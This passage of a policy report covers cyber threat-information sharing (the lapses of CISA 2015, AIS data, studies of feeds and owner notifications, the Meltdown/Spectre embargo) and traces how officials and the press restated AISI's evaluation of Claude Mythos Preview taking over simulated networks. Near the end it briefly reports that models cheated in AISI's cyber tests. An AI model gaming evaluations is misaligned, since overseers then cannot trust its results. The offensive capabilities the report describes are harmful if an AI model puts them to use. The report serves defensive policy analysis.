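Removing names lets a bank warn its competitors about a break-in without admitting that it was the victim. Company lawyers also worried that customers might sue over shared data or that officials might treat the exchange as collusion. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission tried to reassure them that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law.

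Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the Act's liability protection extends to antitrust law and covers sharing between companies as well as with the government. The Act also exempts what companies share from federal and state disclosure laws. Sharing is voluntary, but companies that share must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

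The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is technical information about a threat, such as the internet address of a machine attackers use or the digital fingerprint of a harmful file. A defensive measure detects or blocks a threat.

A capability finding doesn't fit either definition well. If a developer's unreleased model took over a simulated network and the developer wanted to warn a rival, it would have to argue that a test result counts as an indicator, and the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. But he also wants Congress to update them, for example to cover distillation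 attacks.

### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* reports that Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed another extension on 3 February. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that this extension ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry. Companies that had shared information during the lapses were therefore protected, though they could not have counted on it at the time.

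*Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that a short-term funding package would extend the law to 11 December. In late November, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) still gave that date as the deadline. On 5 December the law was in force and due to expire in six days.

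A longer renewal has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to past work by the agency CISA, which shares its initials with the Act, and Senator Gary Peters has accused him of confusing the two. In *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, Starks (2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension and the Senate version does not.

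The lapses give some evidence of how much the legal protection matters. The Congressional Research Service had warned that sharing between companies might "collapse" without it. But Health-ISAC's chief security officer, Errol Weiss, saw almost no effect on sharing among its members, according to Paubox, an email security company. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" either, though he thought the uncertainty might be discouraging new organisations from joining.

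Both men want Congress to renew the Act, so they had little reason to play down the damage. Their testimony suggests that established groups share information mainly because members know each other and find the sharing useful. It is weaker evidence of what a permanent repeal would do, since members probably expected Congress to restore the Act. A developer sharing a capability finding for the first time would also be more like Daniel's hesitant newcomers than a hospital that has belonged to Health-ISAC for years.

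Daniel was more definite about the effects of budget cuts. He said companies were getting fewer alerts from CISA, and that NIST now adds explanatory detail for only some of the software flaws it lists. Renewing the Act for ten years would not fix either problem.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA built Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to exchange indicators in real time. Participants sign an agreement, set up a server and connect it to their security equipment. When one submits a malicious address, software checks the submission for personal information and sends doubtful cases to an analyst. CISA's server then distributes the indicator, and recipients' equipment can block the address before anyone reads about it.

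Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is free and very fast. If a bank allows automatic blocking, the wait between usable advice and completed action (d3) can shrink to seconds. But joining requires technical staff. *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022), by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), found that smaller agencies and companies lacked the people and equipment to contribute. Some could email a written report but could not convert it into the format AIS needs.

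The DHS inspector general's later review, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives the number of participants and the total volume of indicators and defensive measures shared each year.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
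| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The volume of shared indicators fell by 93% in the first two of those years, largely because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million of them left. The volume recovered in 2024, mainly because one private security platform joined. That platform supplied 89% of the collection available to all participants and 83% of the federal collection, or more than 4 million items in each. Without it, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million.

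Even these totals call for some caution. CISA told the inspectors that volume had grown by 162% between 2019 and 2020, but the inspectors could not confirm this. In 2018, a lack of staff had led CISA to shut down the dashboard that produced such counts. CISA also gave the inspectors contradictory documents about how data moved through the system.

The content of the indicators was a bigger problem than how they were counted. The eight participating organisations that DHS OIG interviewed for the 2022 review generally found that indicators lacked the context they needed to act. Some indicators flagged harmless addresses. When an indicator comes from a classified source, analysts remove the sensitive parts before sharing it, so a bank may learn which address to block without learning who uses it or whether the warning is still current.

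Officials also held information back. According to a summary on Mondaq, which republishes articles by law firms, a separate review by the intelligence agencies' inspector general found that some agencies shared only within the government or with the one sector they knew. Others worried that sharing would endanger ongoing operations.

Participants who stayed were more positive. The ten that gave DHS OIG feedback for its 2025 review said AIS was useful and effective, but the inspectors had approached 135, and those who found AIS useless had probably left already. Running AIS cost about $1 million a month, or roughly $9,500 for each participant in 2024. The cost per organisation helped is lower, because some participants are ISACs that pass indicators on to their members.

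In 2023 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported that all seven responsible agencies had written the sharing procedures the Act required, but AIS had its fewest participants that year. Evidence that officials met their deadlines is therefore not enough to show that Gold Eagle or the White House framework is working.

In 2024, CISA promised to revitalise its threat-sharing system, AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. A year later, the agency had a recruitment plan that its leaders had not approved, and it had not decided whether to keep AIS in the long term.

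### Feeds that barely overlap

Companies can also buy lists of indicators, called feeds, or download free ones. If each feed caught most attacks, the feeds should largely overlap. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of malicious files, collected over nearly eight months.

They measured how much one feed adds to another. If A and B are two feeds, the share of A that is missing from B is

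Diff(A, B) = |A \ B| / |A|

where |A \ B| is the number of indicators in A but not in B. A result of 0 means that B already contains everything in A, while 1 means that the two have nothing in common. A buyer who already has B can use this to see how much of A would be new.

Threat-intelligence feeds overlapped little, so a company could subscribe to a dozen and still miss a great deal. Among IP addresses that had scanned the internet for weaknesses, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses that had tried to guess passwords, and over 97% for the other kinds of threat, such as spam and malicious software.

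The 47 address feeds also varied in accuracy. Twenty-one included addresses belonging to popular websites, so a company that blocked every address on one of those feeds would have cut off harmless sites. The FBI's December advice to investigate the addresses linked to Artex before blocking them reflects the same danger.

Expensive feeds had similar gaps. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a market where such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second did so on average more than a month after the first.

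In a broader comparison covering five months of 2018, 44 indicators appeared on both vendors' lists. These made up 13% of the first vendor's list and 1.3% of the second's, so the lists contained roughly 340 and 3,400 indicators. If the vendors had found their indicators independently, the second would have caught an estimated 13% of all the relevant activity and the first an estimated 1.3%. The true figures could be higher, because vendors with customers in different places would see different attacks.

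Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence and found that they cared more about saving their analysts' time than about catching every threat. They valued small, carefully chosen feeds, as well as reports that explained who was attacking and why. One head of security operations said a commercial feed had "negative value" because it caused so many false alarms. The leader of an intelligence team at an oil and gas company often got information earlier from others in its sector than from paid providers, which is a point in favour of ISACs.

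Sharing can add more when a group concentrates on a new threat. Bouwman and Le Pochat, in *Helping hands* (2022), studied volunteers who pooled information about cyberattacks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing abuse-detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the website names on the group's blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. A similar group might help with AI-assisted attacks in their first months, while ordinary feeds still miss many of them.

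### Telling owners directly

Researchers have also tested the effect of emailing the owners of vulnerable machines. The best-known experiment followed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let outsiders read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014 and made news around the world.

Three weeks after the Heartbleed vulnerability was disclosed, many servers still had it. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), scanned the internet for these servers and randomly split their operators into two groups, in an experiment covering about 150,000 machines. They emailed the first group immediately and the second more than a week later. Before the second group was emailed, the patching rate was 39.5% in the first group and 26.8% in the second.

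That is an increase of nearly half, or about one extra repair for every eight warnings. It is an impressive result for an email, especially after three weeks of news coverage. But about 60% of the notified group had not patched in that time, though a patch was available and the email identified the machine that needed it.

Two studies from 2016 were less encouraging. In one, *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Ben Stock and colleagues tried to warn the owners of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. They sent 35,832 reports through various channels, but only 2,064 (5.8%) reached someone who could act. Owners who read the report fixed the problem about 40% of the time. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable, only a slightly smaller share than in a comparison group that received no warning.

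The effect of a warning is at most the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance that the reader acts:

0.058 × 0.40 ≈ 0.023

The campaign can account for repairs at only about 2.3% of the sites, and some of those owners might have fixed the problem anyway. Better wording could at most have persuaded all of the owners who were reached to make repairs, instead of 40% of them, and that would still have fixed only 5.8% of sites. Finding the right contact for every site would have had a far larger effect.

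In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Frank Li and colleagues compared several ways of warning the owners of vulnerable systems. Some of their warnings concerned industrial control systems exposed to the internet, the same kind of problem as in the August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers. They sent some warnings straight to the contact listed for a network and others through a national response team or its American counterpart, US-CERT. The direct emails worked best when the message itself contained the details. Most recipients still did nothing, and reminders did not help.

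Li also worked on a much larger study with Google, *Remedying Web Hijacking* (2016), which covered 760,935 website hijackings. Owners whom Google could contact directly were over 50% more likely to clean up their sites, and their infections were at least 62% shorter. The study was not randomised, so part of the difference may be that owners who register with Google are more attentive. More than 12% of the cleaned sites were compromised again within 30 days, often because the owner had removed the symptoms without fixing the original weakness.

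### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

The closest precedent for telling selected companies first is the embargo over Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in computer processors. Processors save time by predicting which instructions they will need next and starting on them early. Attackers could use the traces this leaves to read protected data, such as another program's passwords. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's chips, while Spectre affected nearly every modern computer and phone.

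Google's security researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors on 1 June 2017. Over the following months, others learned of them in confidence, including large companies that would have to write fixes, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, and some developers of the Linux operating system. The group planned to announce the flaws together on 9 January 2018.

Intel did not warn the US government before the flaws became public. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had warned some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. Intel later told Congress that it had seen no sign of attackers using them. This was a poor reason for leaving out the agency that would have to advise everyone else, since the advice needed to be ready before any attacks began.

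Many smaller companies also got no advance notice, nor did the developers of OpenBSD. Several smaller cloud companies had to start work on the day of the announcement, when their larger competitors had already protected most of their machines.

The flaws stayed secret for 216 days but became public six days earlier than planned. Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed that they were making an unusually large and urgent change to how the system handles memory. The technology news site The Register published the story on 2 January, and the companies announced the flaws the next day.

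Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre, which now runs the platform behind Gold Eagle, first advised people to replace their processors. That was technically the only complete fix, but people couldn't follow the advice because replacements without the flaws did not exist. The centre soon recommended installing updates instead. The companies that had known about the flaws for months could have told the centre in December that replacement was not an option.

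Long notice did not guarantee good patches either. On 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing one of its updates because it made computers restart unexpectedly. Secrecy had reduced the number of people who could find mistakes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, complained that Intel had kept teams at different Linux companies apart, so they couldn't work on the fixes together.

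The embargo still achieved much of what its organisers wanted. Large cloud services had defences in place on the day the flaws became public, and nobody has shown that attackers used the flaws before then. This was partly luck, because other research groups independently found the same flaws during 2017, and a hostile group could have done so too.

Early notice also becomes harder to keep secret as the list grows. If each recipient independently has a probability p of leaking, the chance that n recipients all keep the secret is

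(1 − p)^n

If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking, which is an invented figure, the secret would hold about 90% of the time with 11 recipients, 61% with 50, and 13% with 200. Adding one national cyber agency to a list of 11 lowers the chance of keeping the secret by less than one percentage point. Accurate public advice is worth that added risk, unless the agency is much more likely to leak than the companies.

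### New arrangements for AI

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 information-sharing agreement applies the idea of an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) to AI developers. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, and concentrates on risks to national security and public safety, such as serious cyberattacks. The Forum's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

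Developers can use a capability finding better than operators can. If OpenAI learns that a rival's model can take over a simulated network, it can run a similar test on its own models, strengthen its safeguards and protect its model files from theft. But developers compete to release the most capable model, and sharing an early result can reveal a developer's progress to its rivals, so they have a reason to share late or vaguely.

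Outsiders can't judge how well this works, because the members don't appear to have published a count of what they have exchanged. The agreement also doesn't include operators such as hospitals, which learn of a finding only if a member or the Forum passes it on.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader center, the AI-ISAC, which the Department of Homeland Security would run to share information about AI security threats across all critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC not tied to a specific sector, and that layoffs at CISA could make it difficult to run.

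Eleven months later the AI-ISAC was still a recommendation. Commenting on Trump's executive order of June 2026, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy compared the AI-ISAC with Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the order created. The centre saw both as parts of a long-term system for coordinating the response to AI cyber risks, but Gold Eagle has no clear role for test results. The AI-ISAC does not appear to have launched publicly since.

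An AI-ISAC would not belong to any one sector, which is both its main attraction and its main weakness. A finding about attacks on company networks matters to banks, hospitals and utilities, and one body could explain it once for all of them. But Health-ISAC's members kept sharing through a lapse in the law because they already had a working community, and an AI-ISAC would have to build one among organisations with much less in common. It might do better to write for the existing ISACs and let them contact their members.

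### Indicators, patches and capability findings

The notification studies apply most directly to capability findings. OSFI's email to named officers at each Canadian bank resembles the direct warnings that worked best, while an advisory on a public website helps only if the right person looks for it. CISA could improve its reach by collecting a current security contact for every hospital and water utility before the next alarming test result. Stock's figures suggest that this would achieve more than a better-written advisory.

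AIS shows the danger of relying on a few suppliers, and capability findings come from even fewer. If one leading developer stopped cooperating with the government, perhaps because of a dispute like the one over Anthropic's "supply chain risk" label, officials could lose a large part of their early evidence. Testing models after release would recover some of that evidence, but much of the warning time would have passed by then.

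Automation helps much less with capability findings than with threat indicators. A firewall can block a malicious address on its own, but no machine can turn "completed a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts" into a list of tasks for a particular hospital. AIS indicators drew complaints for lacking context, and a capability finding with the same flaw would be useless to an operator.

Agreement between sources is also more useful in model testing than in threat feeds. A company that pays for two feeds gets nothing from the second if it repeats the first. But if AISI and CAISI test the same model separately and both find that it can take over a network, the second result makes the first more believable. Governments should therefore want some duplication in testing, even if they try to eliminate it in reports of software flaws.

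Capability findings also last longer. Li and colleagues treated many indicators as valid for only 30 days, because attackers change addresses, so the month-long delays between paid feeds would often make an indicator worthless. News that a model can attack weakly defended networks stays relevant, and becomes more relevant as other developers catch up. An agency can take an extra week to make its advice clearer, as long as hospitals still have the months they need to act on it.

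The measurement is the hardest part to copy. Durumeric's team could scan the internet and count the servers that still had Heartbleed. After a capability finding, an agency would have to measure one recommended action at a time. For example, CISA could phone water utilities about controllers exposed to the internet. Its staff can't call every utility on the same day, so they could call in random order and then check whether the utilities called first had disconnected more controllers than those called later.

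## One test result followed from evaluator to advisory

The studies of earlier warnings mostly measured whether a message arrived and whether anyone acted on it. A capability finding can also change along the way, because each agency, regulator and news outlet rewrites it for its own readers. AISI's first test of Mythos Preview is a good result to follow because the original post is short, public and carefully qualified. AISI published the post on 13 April 2026, according to Wiss' *Claude Mythos* (2026).

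By the end of the month, two British ministers, a communications regulator and several cyber agencies had restated the result or overlooked it. Ofcom's letter to operators, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), linked to AISI's post. Journalists covered it too, including CyberScoop, in *Here's how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos*, and Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*

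The table compares the original facts with the later versions. A writer can drop a caveat, add an inference, get a number wrong, repeat something out of date, or get another fact wrong. The last two rows cover news surrounding the test. One of them comes from an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Its entry on the April meeting at the US Treasury is titled *US Regulators Warn Banks of AI-Driven Cyber Risks from Anthropic Model*.

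| Original | Restatement | Type of change | Could it change an operator's decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing Cooling Tower "does not necessarily show that the model is bad" at industrial attacks | Australian Signals Directorate: the model "frequently failed to progress", particularly between IT and industrial systems | Lost caveat, added inference | Yes |
| All 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts; an average of 22 over all ten | CyberScoop: an average of 24 steps in three of the ten | Wrong number | Possibly |
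| Challenges graded by difficulty, including "technical non-expert" | CyberScoop: a narrower gap between non-expert and apprentice "users" | Added inference | Possibly |
| "Significant improvement" on multi-step attacks | Quinn: the model "struggles more with complex, real-world attack chains" | Added inference | Possibly |
| The same finding | Black: "incrementally more capable" | Added inference | Unlikely |
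| Length of cyber tasks doubling every 4.7 months | Kendall and Jarvis: capabilities doubling "every 4 months" | Wrong number | Unlikely |
| Independent evaluation published on 13 April | Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, 16 April: no independent evaluation yet | Stale information | Unlikely |
| Anthropic announced the model on 7 April | California Cybersecurity Integration Center: 14 April | Wrong fact | No |
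| Scott Bessent was Treasury Secretary | OECD: Janet Yellen | Wrong fact | No |

### The failure on Cooling Tower

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, has only seven steps. Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT section in April, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show the model was weak at attacking operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment.

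On 30 April the Australian Signals Directorate told Australian organisations that the model often failed to progress where the tests introduced segmentation or more complex environments, particularly between IT and OT, and that it needed extra prompting. The Directorate concluded that existing controls, if properly implemented, "remain an effective friction against AI-enabled attacks". Its account omitted AISI's caveat and treated a failure in the office part of the range as evidence about the barrier around industrial machinery.

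The Directorate may have had another source for the details. AISI's April post doesn't mention segmentation as an obstacle or any extra prompting. It refers to network segments only when explaining why AISI built The Last Ones, the range the model finished. The details may have come from AISI's separate paper on the ranges or from conversations between officials in the two countries. AISI had introduced its research on the two ranges, with tests of seven models, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so any details taken from that research probably describe older models. Wherever the details came from, the Cooling Tower failure alone can't support the conclusion about existing controls.

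The Directorate's news page lists the notice under 8 May, so many readers probably saw it then. Five days later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower. The Directorate couldn't have cited that result before AISI published it, and the version AISI tested in April had failed. But the Directorate wrote about "Claude Mythos" as if it were one model with fixed abilities. Others made the same mistake that spring. Epoch AI explains that some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were looking at results from the earlier version.

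The lost caveat matters because utilities have expensive decisions to make about this boundary. *Mythos-class AI and operational technology*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, advises companies that run plants, pipelines and ports. These companies have to decide which equipment to patch, which to isolate, and when shutting down would be safer. A board that believed AI models usually get stuck at the edge of the office network could reasonably put off the isolation work.

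Real attackers have tried to get past that edge. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* describes an intruder with no demonstrated industrial expertise who used AI against a water utility. Within hours of getting into the utility's IT systems, the intruder had found a route towards its industrial systems and was pursuing it.

The Directorate's recommendations were better than its account of the test. It still told organisations to assume that intruders would get in and to limit how far they could move. A utility that followed all of this advice would have checked its segmentation anyway, but readers who remembered only the reassurance might not have.

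News outlets drew similar conclusions. Lawyers Weekly's *Anthropic Mythos* listed as a caveat that the model had failed the industrial range "entirely", but gave no reason for the failure. UC Today wrote that, according to AISI, the model "still struggles" with scenarios like Cooling Tower, which is close to the reading AISI had warned against.

### Errors that understated or overstated the threat

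CyberScoop reported that in three of the ten simulations, Mythos Preview completed an average of 24 of the 32 steps. In fact it completed all 32 steps in three attempts and averaged 22 steps over all ten. The other seven attempts therefore averaged about

(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) / 7 ≈ 17.7 steps

Confusing 22 with 24 is harmless, but omitting the three complete takeovers would lead a reader to think the model had never gained control of the network. A hospital might then decide it could wait another year to pay for network monitoring.

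The same article treated AISI's difficulty levels as descriptions of people. It concluded that the model was closing the gap between amateur and mid-level hackers, but no amateurs took part in the tests. The claim could still be true, but showing that would require an uplift trial.

The subheading on Quinn's article presented the model as strong on isolated tasks and weaker on long attacks. The raw success rates fit that description, at 73% for expert challenges and 30% for the full corporate attack. But the two tests differ greatly in difficulty, and AISI had seen the more significant improvement on the long attacks. A reader could easily conclude that long attacks were the reassuring part of the results. Quinn's opening paragraph was more careful and correctly reported that AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

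Communications companies in Britain could read two official descriptions of the test within a week. Kendall and Jarvis called the model "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any AISI had assessed, while Black called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws. AISI had found "continued improvement" on the separate challenges and "significant improvement" on the ranges, so each description matches one of AISI's two findings. Ofcom's version probably did little harm, because Ofcom called the result "a clear escalation in capability" in the next sentence and linked to AISI's post.

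The ministers' figure for the speed of progress is further from the original than it looks. If a capability doubles every 4 months, it grows over a year by a factor of

2^(12/4) = 8

AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months implies growth by a factor of 5.9 in a year, so the ministers overstated a year's growth by about a third. They also applied the figure to "frontier model capabilities" in general, but AISI had measured only the length of cyber tasks that models could complete. Few operators would have made a different decision with the correct figure, and the newest models had exceeded the 4.7-month trend anyway.

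### Errors that changed little

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre wrote that nobody had independently evaluated the model, and gave Anthropic's restrictions on access as the reason. The claim was three days out of date. A sceptical manager might have taken it as a reason to wait for confirmation, but the Centre told organisations on the same page to patch without delay.

California's mistake about the date of Anthropic's announcement is harmless in practice because operators don't need the date. But it would mislead anyone measuring how fast agencies respond, because the bulletin would seem to have taken 14 days instead of 21. According to Kendall and Jarvis's letter, OpenAI had announced an expansion of its own cyber access programme on 14 April. The bulletin's writers may have confused the two announcements, though there is no evidence that they did.

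The California Cybersecurity Integration Center did more harm by leaving AISI out of its advisory altogether, which it published 15 days after the evaluation. It cited Anthropic's statement that the model was at or near the limit of nearly all existing cyber tests, but did not tell readers that a government body had also tested the model or that the simulated networks had no active defenders.

The OECD entry also misspells the model's name as "Claude Mitos", so a search for "Mythos" could miss it. Neither this error nor naming the wrong Treasury Secretary will cause anyone to patch the wrong machine.

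### Accurate restatements

Several news articles reported the result accurately. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* kept the condition that somebody must first get the model "through the door" of a small, poorly defended network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quoted AISI's conclusion directly. In May, Help Net Security reported both the success on Cooling Tower and AISI's warning that the evidence did not cover defended networks.

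Some of the documents with errors were accurate on other points. The news site CyberScoop correctly explained that the model had faltered in the IT section of Cooling Tower, a caveat that a national cyber agency left out. The Directorate correctly reported that the test networks lacked active defenders and that the model was still improving as it used more computing power.

In these documents, the accurate accounts mostly stayed close to AISI's wording, and several of the errors came from writers who interpreted the result or shortened it to a single phrase. The documents are not a random sample, so they can't show how often restatements are inaccurate.

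### How the errors got in

Some of the writers were in a hurry. Kendall and Jarvis wrote two days after AISI's post and cited an estimate that AISI had not yet published, so their readers couldn't check it for another 28 days. But the Directorate issued its notice 17 days after AISI's post, and haste is a poor explanation for California's errors.

California relied heavily on second-hand accounts. Its bulletin credits Reuters with a report of 22 April that unauthorised users had got into Mythos Preview. The URL it cites for that story is dated 21 April and credits Bloomberg News, so California was at least two steps from the original reporting. In New Zealand, the NCSC cited "significant commentary in recent weeks" as part of the background to its advice.

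The bulletin also seems to have had no careful final check. One of its links still contains a drafter's question, "and also the cal-CSIC email?", and each page carries a standard warning that the centre does not guarantee the document's accuracy.

Agencies may also copy from each other. Ireland's NCSC described Mythos Preview as "currently unavailable for independent testing". The Irish and Isle of Man statements both refer to the way "hardware and software vulnerabilities are identified and patched". One agency may have borrowed from the other, or both may have used a third text. If so, a single outdated sentence misinformed readers in two places, and anyone who read both statements would have taken the second as confirmation of the first.

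The OECD's mistakes came from the software that wrote its summary, which the organisation labels "AI generated". It also warns that the monitor's information does not represent its official views. "Mitos" is Spanish for "myths", so the software may have worked from a Spanish-language article. A person who knew the story would have noticed both errors quickly, but both were still there on 25 November, more than seven months after the meeting.

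### Correcting a notice after publication

AISI published its May result in a new post, where it explained that the figures came from a newer version of the model and that later versions "can also meaningfully change our estimates". On 21 July, 69 days later, AISI's April post still had no link to the new result. Anyone who followed Ofcom's link to the April post would have read that the model could not complete Cooling Tower.

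The Australian Signals Directorate could have corrected its May notice when it published its update on AI harnesses, which Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* dates to 13 July. Instead, it referred readers to the notice for what the models "likely can, and cannot, do" and described its advice as "largely unchanged". The advice did not need to change, but the notice's account of the test did, because AISI had reported the success on Cooling Tower 61 days earlier.

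Critical infrastructure operators did get a more urgent message that month. On 6 July, the Australian Signals Directorate warned in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) that attackers may use AI to move rapidly from an initial break-in to disruption. An operator who read both documents would have had to decide which to believe about the barrier around its industrial systems.

The British government has a better way of showing changes. The web page for Kendall and Jarvis's letter has a public change log, which records that officials added guidance to the cover page on 22 April. The log lists no correction to the 4-month figure, so having a log doesn't ensure that anyone makes corrections.

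AISI's posts have no such log, which makes some errors hard to trace. Help Net Security quotes the May post as referring to "defended enterprise systems", but AISI's text now reads "defended, real-world systems". Either Help Net Security misquoted the post or AISI edited it without marking the change. AISI could also have first published the figure of 24 steps that CyberScoop reports and corrected it later, but UC Today also gives 22, which makes a slip by CyberScoop more likely.

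AISI reported in July that models had cheated in its cyber tests. An agency that had quoted the April success rates would then have needed to find out whether this discovery changed any of them.

Reports of software flaws are easier to correct because a CVE number lets everyone attach new information to the same record. AISI could give each test result a permanent number, name the version of the model it tested, and add a dated note to the old post when a newer result changes its meaning. Agencies that cited the number could sign up for those notes. The Directorate would then have needed to add only one sentence to its notice in May, reporting that a newer version had finished the industrial range.

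## Whether the warnings were exaggerated

Restating a warning accurately doesn't help if the warning itself was wrong. In April 2026, critics accused Anthropic of overselling the danger of Mythos Preview. By June, Anthropic was itself complaining of exaggeration, because the US government had forced it to withdraw a newer model, Claude Fable 5, over a weakness the company considered minor.

### What Anthropic claimed in April

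Anthropic claimed on 7 April that Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the model had already found thousands of serious ones. The company expected similar models to spread soon and warned that the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". In the technical post, Carlini and colleagues added that people with no security training could use the model to attack software.

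The evidence was strongest on writing attacks. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks on flaws in Firefox 147, while the older Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. This appears to be the 72.4% result from the system card, since 181 successes at that rate means 250 attempts. If so, the same caution applies, because the rate fell to 4.4% without the two bugs the model exploited most often. That was still well above Opus 4.6's rate.

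Carlini and colleagues also ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software. Opus 4.6 caused one crash of medium severity and none more severe. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs.

The claim about thousands of flaws rested on a sample of 198 of the model's reports. Contractors had checked these and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the rest were as accurate, they would have over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

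The post offers only anecdotes about untrained users. Some Anthropic engineers without security training asked for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning. The post doesn't report how many tried and failed, and engineers at an AI company are not typical amateurs.

The forecast that similar models would spread had a better argument behind it. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every leading developer was also pursuing.

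### Commercial interest

Anthropic had a lot to gain from its warnings. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that by June the company had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares. American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* quotes Alex Stamos, who called the company's framing a "marketing schtick". Ramez Naam, a technology investor, called the release "relatively normal" and said it was "not bending the curve". Schneier called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and wrote that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws, though he cited no test.

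A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Anthropic also gave up sales by holding the model back. Many of those who disputed its claims had something to sell as well. Stamos works for an AI security company, and VulnCheck, which audited Anthropic's list of flaws, sells information about flaws.

### Extrapolating from 198 reports

Tom's Hardware, whose analysis Quinn summarises, objected that Anthropic had extrapolated its figure of thousands of flaws from fewer than 200 reviewed reports. The sample was large enough, since a random draw of 198 reports would give the 89% a margin of error of about four percentage points. But Anthropic sent the contractors the flaws that looked most severe instead of a random sample, so the result might not hold for the rest.

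Anthropic published a much larger sample on 22 May. Reviewers, most of them from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved one of those two ratings. The model had given them to 6,202 flaws altogether, which suggests

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

serious flaws in open-source code alone. Maintainers have been stricter. In Garrity's comparison they rated 51.3% of flaws high or critical, against Claude's 91.5%. Cutting the estimated number of real flaws by the same proportion gives

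6,202 × 0.906 × (51.3 / 91.5) ≈ 3,150

So "thousands" is still accurate even under the harsher test, but the model rated many flaws as more severe than they were. A security manager who read in April that experts agreed with the model 89% of the time could reasonably have trusted its ratings, and would then have treated many moderate flaws as emergencies.

Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's public list contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202), and he questioned whether over 90% could be genuine. His doubt is fair, but the list then held another 2,096 reports that maintainers had received and not yet fixed. Maintainers may also dismiss false alarms faster than they fix real flaws.

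### Cheap models and the same flaws

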